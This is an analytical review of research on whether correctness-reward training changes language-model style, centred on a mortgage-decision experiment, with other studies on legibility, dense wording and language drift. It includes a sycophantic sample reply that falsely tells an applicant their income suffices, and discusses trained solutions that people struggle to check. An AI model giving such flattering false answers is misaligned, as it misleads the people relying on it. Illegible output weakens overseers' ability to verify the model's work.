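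The same judge matched only 70% of the labels on 135 pieces of feedback from Zhao and Hawkins's data. It identified all 31 blunt remarks but only one of 14 hints. Li and colleagues point out that the labelers knew what the speaker really thought. Someone who knows that the speaker disliked the recital will read "It was interesting" as a hint, but anyone else could take it as faint praise or plain fact. This reasonably explains the judge's errors, but an applicant reading a lender's letter doesn't know what the lender really thought either.

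Hints also lose information. Li and colleagues had a model rewrite remarks in each style while keeping their meaning. Both researchers judged that the meaning had survived in 12 of 13 rewrites with negative politeness, but in only one of 13 hints. The exact numbers are uncertain because one researcher was much stricter than the other, but the gap is very wide. A lender who wants to be gentle should therefore apologize and state the refusal rather than hint at it.

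### Politeness, warmth and sycophancy

Warmth is expressed care for the reader's feelings, and sycophancy is agreeing with someone in order to please them. Suppose an applicant who earns too little asks whether their income is high enough. The reply could be any of these:

- Polite: "Thank you for asking. Your income is $300 a month short."
- Warm: "I know how much this house means to you. Your income is $300 a month short."
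- Sycophantic: "You are right, and thank you for checking. Your income is high enough."

The polite and warm replies give the applicant the same fact, while the sycophantic one gives a false answer. But the narrow density is 0.18 for the polite reply, 0.15 for the sycophantic one and 0 for the warm one, so it barely distinguishes politeness from sycophancy and doesn't detect warmth. Trainers who want a kinder model need to know which of these qualities they are rewarding, especially because training for warmth can make a model less accurate.

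Softened criticism falls between politeness and sycophancy. In another experiment, Zhao and Hawkins had models choose among eight fixed replies, such as "It was bad" and "It wasn't terrible". When the speaker aimed to describe a poor performance accurately, people often chose "It was bad", while the models sometimes chose the softer wording. "It wasn't terrible" is true of a mediocre recital, but it leaves the performer with a better impression of it than the speaker had.

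The models also hedged their praise more than people did when they wrote freely about good performances. Zhao and Hawkins worry that readers will take such praise as weaker than the writer intended, though they did not test this. In a loan letter, similar hedging could make an approval sound doubtful, and a softened refusal could leave the applicant unsure whether the answer was no.

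## The mortgage experiment: readability and politeness after training for correct decisions

Cheng and colleagues wanted a model that could decide on a mortgage application and explain the decision to both the loan officer and the applicant. They found style drift incidentally, when they scored the notes to applicants, and their measurements are consistent with several causes.

### The loan files

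US lenders report mortgage applications under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, and the records are public. Cheng and colleagues used only the 2024 records because the model was less likely to have memorized them in its initial training. They excluded applications that the lender had neither approved nor denied, such as those the applicant had withdrawn.

The researchers also deleted fields that are filled in only when a loan goes through, such as total loan costs, because these would have revealed the answer. To comply with fair-lending law, they removed race, ethnicity and sex. Each file still had 41 variables, including the loan amount, the property value and the applicant's income. A template turned these into a short description for the model.

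The public records leave out detailed credit histories, so nobody could predict every decision from the records alone. Gradient boosting, a standard statistical method for this kind of data, was the most accurate of the four methods that Cheng and colleagues tried. It matched the lender's decision 88.1% of the time.

The applicant's prompt required an approval note to say what went well and offer one or two tips for keeping good credit. A denial note had to list the main reasons in plain language and give specific steps to improve the applicant's chances next time. These are different kinds of text, so the average scores can change just because the model approves more people.

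### Two rounds of training

The raw model, Qwen3-4B, has about four billion weights. Cheng and colleagues first fine-tuned it on GPT-5's notes and decisions for 30,000 loans. When GPT-5 had to retry a loan, they asked it to diagnose its mistake and write a new answer that read like a first attempt. GPT-5's answers did not include its private reasoning, so this stage did not directly train the reasoning that Qwen3-4B writes before each note.

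The correctness stage used 15,000 other loans and took about 30 hours on two graphics processors. GRPO updated a single adapter, and the reward depended only on the decision. Lenders had approved about three-quarters of the applications, but Cheng and colleagues used denials for half of the training loans so that the model could not do well in training by approving everyone.

They tested each version of the model on loans that it had not seen in training. These are the results with the applicant's prompt:

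| Model | Accuracy | Share approved, among loans the lender approved | Share denied, among loans the lender denied | Share of all loans approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 63.2% | 64.5% | 59% | 59% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 71.7% | 71.8% | 71% | 61% |
| After the correctness stage | 84.0% | 88.9% | 69% | 75% |

The last two columns are derived from figures in the paper but do not appear in it. Those figures also imply that lenders had approved about 76% of the test loans, so a program that approved every loan would have been right more often than the raw model or the model after supervised fine-tuning. The model exceeded that accuracy only after the correctness stage. All of the stage's gain came from approving more of the loans that lenders had approved, and the model became no better at identifying the ones they had refused.

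### How the notes changed

Cheng and colleagues report the style of the notes to applicants for the raw model and for the model after the correctness stage:

| Score | Raw model | After the correctness stage |
|---|---|---|
| Readability grade, mean | 6.866 | 9.374 |
| Readability grade, median | 6.981 | 9.272 |
| Readability grade, standard deviation | 2.136 | 1.154 |
| Readability grade, lowest to highest | 0.000 to 13.360 | 5.148 to 15.647 |
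| Politeness density, mean | 0.223 | 0.169 |
| Politeness density, median | 0.224 | 0.175 |
| Politeness density, standard deviation | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| Politeness density, lowest to highest | 0.000 to 0.359 | 0.068 to 0.287 |

The average reading grade of the notes rose from just below 7 to above 9, past the limit of 8 that Cheng and colleagues later set for applicants. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about 70% of the raw model's notes were within that limit, compared with only about 12% after the correctness stage.

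The reading grades also became more uniform. The raw model wrote some very easy notes and some hard ones, but after the correctness stage most notes fell between grades 8 and 11. A lender would then have had to fix nearly all of the notes, compared with a minority of the raw model's.

Politeness density fell by about a quarter, which could mean that the model dropped courtesies or that it added other text around them. For example, a note with 22 marker tokens out of 100 would reach the new average if it kept all its markers and grew to about 130 tokens. Cheng and colleagues do not report the length of the notes, so we can't tell which happened.

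The paper calls the shift "potentially a side effect of optimizing for prediction correctness" and adds a second round of reinforcement learning for tone in response. Later it concludes, less cautiously, that tuning for correct decisions "alone" can make notes less readable and less polite. The evidence supports the cautious version, because the two sets of notes differed in more than the correctness reward.

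### Other possible causes

The most serious gap is that Cheng and colleagues give no style scores for the model after supervised fine-tuning. That stage trains the model to reproduce wording, so its style may well change there. If GPT-5 writes to applicants at about a ninth-grade level, copying its notes could have raised the grade level of the model's text before the model received any correctness reward.

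The paper doesn't give the reading grade of GPT-5's notes either. GPT-5 had the same instructions to be polite and avoid jargon, so its notes may have been easier to read than the raw model's. If so, supervised fine-tuning would have lowered the grade, and the correctness stage would have raised it by more than two and a half grades.

#### Temperature

Cheng and colleagues also ran the models at different temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks the next token. At temperature 1, it uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favor the likeliest tokens more strongly, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the likeliest one. If a model gives "denied" a probability of 0.5 and "declined" 0.1, "denied" is five times as likely as "declined" at temperature 1 and about ten times as likely at 0.7.

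The researchers tested their trained models at temperature 0 to avoid random variation in the results. They tested the raw model at temperature 1 to match GPT-5, which allowed only that setting at the time. They describe these settings for the test of decisions, and the style scores presumably come from the same notes.

This difference could change the average grade even without training. For example, the formal refusal from earlier, "We denied your application because verified income is insufficient to support repayment", has a grade of 14.7. Replacing "insufficient" with "too low" lowers the grade to 11.3. If a model gives "insufficient" a probability of 0.6 and "too low" 0.4, the average grade at temperature 1 is 0.6 × 14.7 + 0.4 × 11.3 = 13.3. At temperature 0 the model always chooses "insufficient", so the average is 14.7. If the probabilities were reversed, temperature 0 would make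 the notes easier to read.

Over a whole note, many such choices would partly cancel out. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), researchers gave one model the same 1,000 prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, with all other settings unchanged. As the temperature rose, a classifier trained to recognize machine-written text became modestly less accurate, but its most important features stayed largely the same. This suggests that temperature has a limited effect on style. The test didn't include temperature 0, where the effect should be strongest, and it wasn't about readability grades.

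Neither setting matches the temperature of 0.6 that Qwen, the model's developer, recommends when the model reasons before it answers. Qwen also warns that always choosing the most likely token can cause worse performance and endless repetition. Some of the raw model's poor accuracy may therefore be due to its setting. This problem doesn't affect the gain from 71.7% to 84.0% in the correctness stage, because Cheng and colleagues tested their own models at the same temperature before and after it.

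#### The mix of decisions

The model approved about 59% of applicants before training and 75% after the correctness stage. If approval notes are harder to read than denial notes, this increase alone would raise the average reading grade level.

The change in decisions explains at most about a quarter of the shift in either readability or politeness. It would explain the most if every approval note from the raw model had one grade and every denial note another. With a standard deviation of 2.1, the two grades would then be about 4.3 apart, and moving 16% of the notes from one kind to the other would change the average by 0.16 × 4.3, or about 0.7 of a grade. The same calculation for politeness gives at most 0.014 of the total drop of 0.055. The true share is probably much smaller, because notes of the same kind surely varied among themselves.

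The increase in approvals may even have hidden some of the drift. An approval note contains good news and doesn't need to explain a refusal, so it is probably easier to read and more polite than a denial note. If so, the extra approvals made the average scores better than they would have been with the old mix of approvals and denials.

#### Missing notes

The raw model's lowest score was exactly 0.000 for both readability and politeness. A real note could contain no politeness markers, but it is unlikely to have a readability grade of exactly zero. Some of the raw model's answers may have contained no note, with the software scoring the empty text as zero. Cheng and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, while Qwen recommends allowing 32,768, so the model may sometimes have reached the limit before it finished reasoning.

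Empty notes would make the raw model's text look easier to read than it was. But few notes can have been empty, because each empty note would score zero for politeness and widen the spread of those scores. Given their standard deviation of 0.044, at most about 4% of the notes could have been empty. Leaving those out would raise the raw model's average reading grade by less than 0.3.

#### A single run

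Cheng and colleagues report one trained model for each stage. They report statistically significant changes in both scores, but their test compares the notes of two particular models. We can't tell from it whether the scores would change again if they repeated the training with a different random seed, the number that determines which answers the software samples and so which ones earn rewards.

Other experiments show that the seed can matter a lot. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained an early version of OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion weights, on arithmetic problems. They rewarded correct answers in four runs that differed only in the seed, and accuracy rose from 2.5% to between 61.5% and 90.5%. A reward for correctness doesn't target readability, so runs might differ even more in style. Sullivan and Koller's finding that separate runs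 developed different linguistic habits is consistent with this.

### A comparison that would isolate the effect

Together, the change in decisions and the missing notes could account for at most about one grade of the shift. That leaves at least a grade and a half for supervised fine-tuning, temperature and the correctness stage, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

Several of the missing comparisons need no new training. Cheng and colleagues could score the notes from the supervised fine-tuned model, which they already tested on the same loans. They could also score approval and denial notes separately, then average the two scores with the same weights for every model, such as 50% each. They could report note length, words per sentence and syllables per word to show what had changed in the text. To remove the effect of temperature, they would have to rerun all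 the models at the same temperature, ideally the recommended 0.6, with several notes per loan to average out the randomness.

These checks would separate the effects of the correctness stage from those of earlier training, but they would not show that rewarding correct decisions caused the drift. The stage also updated the model's weights many times, and any such training might change its style. To test this, researchers can train a second model the same way except with a random reward.

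Random rewards can change how a model writes. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from an earlier generation of the mortgage model's family. Each answer to a math problem had a 50% chance of earning a reward, whether it was right or wrong. The model wrote Python code in 65.0% of its answers before training and in up to 95.6% afterward, although it could not run the code.

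With a true correctness reward, the use of code also rose sharply, then gradually fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. If Shao and colleagues had used only this reward and stopped training early, they might have concluded that it had taught the model to write code. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends runs with uninformative rewards as a standard control. Results differed greatly between model families, so a control for the mortgage study should use Qwen3-4B itself.

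A simple control is to calculate the true rewards for each group of answers and then shuffle them within the group. In the earlier example, five of the eight answers about the Ohio loan earned 1 and three earned 0. After shuffling, five answers would still have an advantage of +0.375 and three would have −0.625, but these values would be assigned at random. The updates would stay about the same size, but the rewards would no longer depend on which answers were right.

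*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) explains that GRPO makes a feature more common if it appears more often in right answers than in wrong answers to the same prompt. Shuffling matters because it breaks any such link between a style and the right decision.

Part of the reward in the mortgage study was already close to random, because when a lender's decision depended on a credit history missing from the file, the model could earn the reward only by luck. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, though in some setups they also lower the final accuracy. This fits the mortgage results, in which the model still learned to make much better decisions. But an uninformative reward still reinforces the wording of the rewarded answer, so the control would also help show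 whether this noise contributed to the drift.

The table below gives invented average grades for four models, all run at the same temperature and with the same mix of decisions. The last two both start from the supervised fine-tuned model.

| Raw model | After supervised fine-tuning | After the correctness reward | After the shuffled reward | Main cause of the original shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
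| 9.3 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 | The difference in temperature |
| 6.9 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 9.4 | Copying GPT-5's notes |
| 6.9 | 7.0 | 9.4 | 9.3 | Reinforcement learning with any reward |
| 6.9 | 7.0 | 9.4 | 7.1 | Rewarding correct decisions |

Real results would probably fall between these cases. The difference between the third and fourth columns would measure how much of the drift came from the information in the reward, which is what people usually mean when they say that training for correctness made the text worse.

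Each kind of training would need several runs. If the average grade typically varies by one grade between runs with different seeds, then with five runs of each kind, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.6 of a grade. The experiment could then detect a drift of two and a half grades, but not one of half a grade. Repeated runs are especially important with random rewards. When Mao and colleagues gave random rewards to a later version of OLMo-2, its accuracy rose by 26.8 points on average, but four of the eight runs produced most of that gain, so a single run could have shown either a large effect or almost none.

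Ten 30-hour runs would take less than two weeks on the two processors that Cheng and colleagues used. They submitted their paper on December 10, 2025, and no later version with any of these comparisons seems to have appeared.

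## Evidence from other models that correctness training makes text harder to read

The mortgage experiment involved one small model and one task. Researchers have also seen text get worse in larger models and on other tasks, though not in every experiment. The problems varied a lot. One model's solutions grew too long and garbled to check, and others stopped answering in the user's language.

### Solutions that people struggled to check

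In an early example from OpenAI, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model solved more problems during training, but its solutions grew longer because it worked through each problem in several ways. Later in training the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still right. After about 8,000 training steps the solutions reached the maximum length, and accuracy dropped sharply.

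Kirchner and colleagues then hired people to check solutions from the starting model and from the trained model after 3,000 and 7,000 steps. The checkers had 45 seconds per solution, with no calculator or scratch paper, and had to judge the whole solution, not just the final answer. They saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so guessing would succeed half the time. The researchers told them to be lenient about language and concentrate on the mathematics.

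The checkers could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones when the starting model had written them. They were noticeably less accurate and took longer with the trained model's solutions. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not solve reliably, where a checker is most needed.

The test involved 75 people and 15,983 judgments, including those on a second model that Kirchner and colleagues had trained to be easy to check. They excluded four people who did no better than chance and capped each person's work at four hours to limit the effects of learning and fatigue.

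Length alone may account for some of the loss. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a person can read roughly 180 words in 45 seconds, so a long solution would be hard to check in time even if every sentence were clear. The starting model also had two worked examples in its prompt, which may have kept its solutions tidy. But neither point explains why the later solutions were unintelligible.

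The experiment has one advantage over the mortgage study. People checked the starting model's solutions after it had learned from human-written mathematics, so the earlier training can't account for the later decline. But Kirchner and colleagues report no run with a random reward, so they can't show that the information in the reward caused the decline. A small KL penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent the drift.

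### Dense wording in current models

More recent complaints are often about text that is too compressed. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, examined 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier in September 2026: four of Anthropic's Claude models, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and two Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models, including three versions of Olmo 3: a base model with only its initial training, one that follows instructions, and one that reasons before it answers.

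The researchers collected three kinds of text. In 120 chats on everyday topics, such as whether to learn guitar at 40, another language model played the user. In 45 coding sessions, the nine strongest models looked for bugs in five public software projects and explained their fixes. All 14 models also wrote a total of 980 persuasive essays for school assignments.

Clark and colleagues then counted constructions that psycholinguists have found slow readers down. The examples below come from the models' text, and the plainer versions are invented.

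| Construction | Example from a model | Plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | the job that you hate |
| Verb made from a noun | "calendar it" | put it in your calendar |
| Lifeless subject with a verb meant for people or animals | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." | The conversation keeps returning to the same point. |
| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | a program that writes music for horror movies |
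| Long dependency | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords." | You won't learn any chords while the guitar sits in the corner. |
| Rare word pairs | "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | I checked that each new test fails on the original code. |

A readability grade can miss this kind of difficulty. The sentence about the conversation eating its own tail has a grade of 5.2, while the plainer version has 6.7.

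To detect rare word pairs, the researchers checked whether neighboring words ever occurred together in a large reference collection. They also roughly estimated surprisal by measuring how hard each text was to predict for a simple program that guesses each word from the two before it. They adjusted dependency length for sentence length, because longer sentences naturally have longer dependencies.

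#### Two comparisons

Whether a model overuses a construction depends on what we compare it with. Clark and colleagues compared model text with human writing where they had something similar. They used film and television subtitles for the chats, Stack Exchange posts for the coding sessions, and 2,934 high-scoring essays by American students in grades 6 to 12.

They also made paraphrases by having software translate every sentence into Japanese and back into English. "Calendar it" would probably come back as something like "put it on the calendar". The round trip roughly keeps the meaning but makes the wording more ordinary. If a construction becomes rarer after the round trip, the model had used it even though another wording was available.

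Compared with these paraphrases, nearly all the frontier models used rare word pairs more often and wrote text that was harder to predict, in all three kinds of text. For the most part, they also used more verbs made from nouns, inanimate subjects, and relative clauses without "that". They used fewer relative clauses *with* "that", which suggests a habit of leaving out optional words. In the chats and coding sessions, they also used more stacked nouns and long dependencies.

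All nine frontier models used inanimate subjects and rare word pairs more often than people did. Most also had longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that" in conversation.

Both comparisons have weaknesses. Translation software tends to smooth out any text, so human writing would probably lose some of its rare word pairs on the round trip too. Clark and colleagues don't report testing this. But the same software changed the text of the Llama models and the Olmo base model much less, so smoothing can't be the whole explanation.

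The comparison with human writing is incomplete. For chats and coding, the researchers did not score the human texts for lifeless subjects, and they used those texts as the reference for deciding which word pairs are rare. The result for all nine models therefore depends on the essays, where the human writers were schoolchildren. The students' uncorrected spelling mistakes should have added rare pairs to the human essays, but the models' essays still had more of them.

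No one tested whether readers understood the models' text less well. The rare word pairs are probably the best evidence that the text is harder to read, because surprisal was the best predictor of reading time in the eye-tracking study by Gruteke Klein and colleagues. The longer dependencies are weaker evidence, because measures based on dependencies mostly failed to predict reading time in that study.

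#### Essays and differences between models

The effects were smaller in the essays. Stacked nouns changed significantly on the round trip for only two models, and dependencies stayed the same or became slightly longer. Clark and colleagues suggest that dense wording may build up over a long exchange, whereas an essay answers a single prompt. A note to a loan applicant also answers a single prompt, so the essays are probably the better guide to how such notes would change.

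Within the Olmo family, rare word pairs increased from the base model to the instruction-following model and again to the reasoning model. The reasoning model's text differed from its paraphrases as much as the frontier models' text did from theirs. However, new releases have not always been harder to read. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than the earlier Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of these the margins of error did not overlap.

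### Whether correctness training is the cause

Clark and colleagues propose that training for mathematics, code and reasoning rewards models for solving problems in few tokens but not for being understood. They argue that correctness rewards are a more plausible cause of the compression than human feedback, which tends to reward longer answers.

The survey of 14 models by Clark and colleagues cannot test whether correctness training makes text harder to read, because the models differ in initial training, size and everything their developers did afterward. The three Olmo models come closest to a controlled comparison, but they differ in more than the reward. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal way to find the cause would be to study frontier models during training, which they call infeasible at scale.

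The researchers ran a small experiment on the mechanism, training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. A correct sentence in the right format earned a reward of 1, and every sentence lost λ for each token. The model could usually choose between two correct wordings that differed by one token, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". They used GRPO with four values of λ from 0 to 0.1, with and without a KL penalty that kept the model close to its raw version, and with three random seeds per setting.

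Without the KL penalty, any length penalty made every run settle on the shorter wording. In the two training-set constructions with an optional "that", the model left the word out more than 98% of the time. People vary more, and tend to include "that" when what follows is hard to predict. The omission also spread to constructions outside the training set, such as "was sure the door was locked". Of four unrelated wording choices, only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", and only without the KL penalty.

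With the KL penalty, the shift was more gradual. Clark and colleagues derive how far it should go if training reaches its optimum:

log odds of short wording after training = log odds before + λ × (tokens saved) ÷ β

Here β is the strength of the KL penalty, and the odds are the probability of the short wording divided by the probability of the long one. Suppose the raw model uses each wording half the time and the short one saves one token. With β at 0.04, the value in the experiment, a λ of 0.01 adds 0.25 to the log odds, so the short wording rises to 56%. A λ of 0.03 raises it to 68%, and a λ of 0.1 to 92%. With λ at zero, both wordings earn the same reward, so the KL penalty keeps them at their original odds.

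The runs with λ at zero and no KL penalty are the closest to the mortgage experiment, because their reward depended only on correctness and format. In these runs, the final share of short wording ranged from 0% to 100% across seeds. Wording can therefore change completely during training with a correctness reward, but the direction of the change varied between runs. A model that always kept "that" would count as easier to read by Clark and colleagues' measures.

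This is a good reason to be cautious about the mortgage notes. They come from a single run, and its KL penalty did not tie the model to its starting point either, so a second run might have produced notes that were easier to read.

The study shows that current models often write text that is hard to read, and that a length penalty can push a small model's writing in a similar direction. It does not show that correctness training made the frontier models' writing dense. Kirchner and colleagues' model became more long-winded under a correctness reward, which suggests that any pressure to be brief has to come from something else, such as a length penalty or limit.

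### Altman on GPT-5.2

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has linked worse writing to work on reasoning and code. At a town hall for developers in January 2026, he was asked about complaints that GPT-5.2 was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, he replied, "I think we just screwed that up." He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into intelligence, reasoning, coding and engineering, and "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another".

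His explanation fits neglect at least as well as drift. He described how OpenAI had divided its limited effort, and did not suggest that rewarding right answers had damaged writing that was good before. GPT-4.5 is also a different model, which OpenAI had promoted for natural conversation and writing, so part of the gap may reflect extra work on the older model. To tell neglect from drift, OpenAI would have to compare GPT-5.2's writing before and after its training on reasoning and code.

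Altman said he hoped later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5. Clark and colleagues still found rare word pairs and lifeless subjects in all three GPT-5.6 models that September. They did not test GPT-5.2 or GPT-4.5, so we can't tell whether the writing had improved.

### Answers in the wrong language

A model's answer is unreadable to a user who doesn't know the language it is in. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) cites a case from *Think Natively* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) in which a reward for accuracy alone reduced language consistency (whether a model answers in the user's language) to zero.

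Zhang and colleagues worked with two models that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1, one with 1.5 billion weights and one with 7 billion. They trained them with GRPO on mathematical problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai, and rewarded only right answers. These are the averages over the five languages:

| Model | Stage | Language consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
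| 1.5 billion weights | Raw model | 5.98% | 34.81% |
| 1.5 billion weights | After supervised fine-tuning | 23.73% | 19.18% |
| 1.5 billion weights | After the correctness reward | 0.00% | 49.99% |
| 7 billion weights | Raw model | 8.32% | 58.58% |
| 7 billion weights | After supervised fine-tuning | 14.10% | 54.93% |
| 7 billion weights | After the correctness reward | 0.00% | 65.93% |

The raw models already answered mostly in English, so they had little consistency to lose. However, the correctness runs seem to have started from the fine-tuned models, because the smaller model's scores are identical to those of another run that started from them. If so, the correctness reward undid what the fine-tuning examples had taught. The smaller model answered about half of the French questions entirely in French after fine-tuning, but none after the correctness reward.

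The measure is also strict, because a response passed only if software detected the user's language and no other in both the reasoning and the answer. A French solution with one English passage could therefore fail. A score of zero doesn't prove that every word was English, although Zhang and colleagues say the models answered in English because English answers earned more reward.

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) measures the share of words that models write in the user's language as they are trained with GRPO on grade-school problems translated into five languages. For some models, this share fell. When asked questions in Ukrainian, Llama-3.2-3B wrote 82.9% of its words in Ukrainian before training and 0.3% after, while its accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%. It switched to English abruptly, between about 100 and 250 training steps, and its accuracy jumped at the same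 time.

### Experiments in which the language held

The same experiments include many cases with little or no drift. The researchers trained three models in each of the five languages, for fifteen combinations. On the grade-school test, the share of words in the user's language fell by more than 75 percentage points in seven combinations and changed by about ten points or less in the other eight. The large drops occurred in all five languages for the English-centered OLMo 2, only in Ukrainian for Llama, and only in Thai for Qwen2.5.

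Accuracy rose in all fifteen combinations. Every model that switched to English gained at least 17.1 points, while the others gained at most 16.3. This suggests that models drift into English when switching earns them a lot of extra reward. OLMo 2 began with very low scores in these languages, so its large gains may also reflect how much it had to learn.

A comparison of two Qwen2.5 training runs supports the idea. After 2,000 steps on easy Korean problems, the model wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean. When the researchers added harder problems and trained for the same number of steps, the share fell to 14.5%, and accuracy on the easy test rose from 43.1% to 47.5%. On a harder test, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 46.7% and Korean almost disappeared. Both runs used the same type of reward, so the language drift depended on the problems.

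*GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a study of nine base models and 11 training languages, also found that results depend on the pairing of model and language. For some pairings, performance fell sharply on languages or tasks outside the training set, even when it improved elsewhere.

The clearest contrary result is from Kirouane and Petrocheilos. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach a Qwen3.6 model to reason in Greek, which the original model had never done in 1,000 tries. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding correct answers, the requested answer format and finishing within the length limit. The reward did not depend on the language.

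| Measure | Before | After the reward | After a random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in Greek | 97.98% | 98.22% | 98.06% |
| Answers without the requested final line | 24.1% | 2.5% | 22.1% |
| Answers that leaked into the reasoning | 3.53% | 0.00% | 3.61% |

The model kept reasoning in Greek, and its answers became better organized. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also ran a control with a random reward, which the mortgage study lacks. The random reward changed almost nothing, so the improvement in format came from the information in the real reward. But the real reward directly encouraged that format, so this is not an example of a correctness reward improving style on its own.

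Several features of the experiment may have kept the model writing in Greek. Of the 2,000 training prompts, 800 were ordinary questions in English, and the same 800 questions also appeared in Greek. Accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, from 73.7% to 77.2%. In an earlier test, changing only the random seed for fine-tuning moved accuracy by as much as 7.7 points, so the model may not have improved at all. If models switch to English mainly when doing so greatly increases their reward, this training would have done little to cause a switch. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tried only one seed for each reward, and they limit their conclusion to their own setup.

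### Politeness

The evidence that correctness training makes text less polite is much weaker. The mortgage experiment appears to be the only published one that measures politeness before and after such training. It covers a single run of one small model in English, and its score only counts politeness markers.

Other researchers had little reason to look for changes in politeness. Most of them trained models on mathematical problems, whose solutions don't usually include courtesies. Kirchner and colleagues told their checkers to overlook language issues. Clark and colleagues' constructions, such as an inanimate subject or a missing "that", can make a letter harder to follow without making it rude.

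A small test by Kirouane and Petrocheilos comes closest to a second measurement. They gave their models 46 tasks that required switching between the formal and informal "you" in Greek, which makes this distinction as German does, and had a language model judge the results. After supervised fine-tuning, the Qwen model's score fell from 45 to 42, OpenAI's GPT-OSS stayed at 39, and two Nvidia models improved, one of them from 37 to 43.

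These scores were measured before the reinforcement learning, so they are not evidence about the effect of correctness rewards. The test also measures whether a model can be formal when asked. The mortgage model's prompt asked for politeness throughout, but the model's politeness density still fell.

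## Why a reward that ignores style can still change it

A correctness reward has no term for style, but training on it changes a model's style in some experiments and not in others. Five explanations fit at least part of the evidence. Several may apply to the same model, and each implies different results.

### Selection: right answers may already read differently

A model's right answers may differ in style from its wrong ones before training starts. For example, a loan note that leads to the right decision may be more likely to mention a debt-to-income ratio. If so, training that makes right answers more common makes their style more common too.

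For example, among the eight invented answers about the Ohio loan, "Thank you" opened one of the five right answers and one of the three wrong ones. The advantages of those two answers, 0.375 and −0.625, add up to −0.25, so the update makes "Thank you" less likely. The sum is negative because "Thank you" was proportionally more common among the wrong answers.

With a KL penalty, we can calculate where this process ends. Write π₀(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, r(y) for the answer's reward, and β for the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

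average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

To find it, we set the derivative for each answer's probability to zero while keeping the total probability at 1. The result is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula that Clark and colleagues derived for short and long wordings is a special case of this one.

When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, every right answer's probability grows by the same factor relative to the wrong ones, so any two right answers keep their relative odds. If the starting model was twice as likely to write a plain correct refusal as a formal correct one, the trained model is too.

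Now let s(y) be a style score, such as a readability grade. Differentiating the average of s under this policy gives

d(average s) / d(1/β) = average(s × r) − average(s) × average(r)

The right-hand side is the covariance of style and reward. It is positive if answers with higher style scores tend to be right. If style and correctness are unrelated, it is zero and the average style does not change.

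Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right. The right answers have a grade of 8 and the wrong ones a grade of 5, so the average is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8. The covariance is 0.6 × 0.4 × (8 − 5) = 0.72. A weak penalty lets the model change more:

| β | Share of answers that are right | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.0% | 6.80 |
| 10 | 62.4% | 6.87 |
| 1 | 80.3% | 7.41 |
| 0.5 | 91.7% | 7.75 |
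| 0.2 | 99.6% | 7.99 |

At β = 10 the grade rises by about 0.72/10, as the covariance predicts. But no value of β raises it above 8.0, the average grade of the starting model's correct answers.

Cheng and colleagues penalized distance from the model's previous version rather than from a fixed starting point. Each round multiplies the odds of right answers by the same factor, so the share of right answers can approach 100%, but the right answers still keep the same odds relative to one another.

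#### The limit for the mortgage notes

The raw model was right about 63.2% of applicants, and the average grade of the notes rose from 6.866 to 9.374. If selection alone caused the shift and went all the way to its limit, the raw model's right notes must have averaged 9.374. Its wrong notes would then have averaged

(6.866 − 0.632 × 9.374) / 0.368 = 2.6

Two groups of notes that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3.3 grades, even if every note within a group had the same grade. The actual standard deviation was 2.136. With that spread, the right notes could have been at most 4.4 grades harder than the wrong ones, and selection could have raised the average by at most 1.6 grades. At the 84.0% accuracy the model reached, selection could have added at most 0.9 grades.

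The same goes for politeness. Selection could have lowered the density by at most 0.02 at that accuracy, and it fell by 0.055.

These limits assume that all loans were equally hard for the raw model, but it may have got some right every time and others almost never. If its rare correct notes about the hard loans were very difficult to read, they would barely have affected the average or the spread before training. Training could make such notes common, and the shift could then be larger than 1.6 grades.

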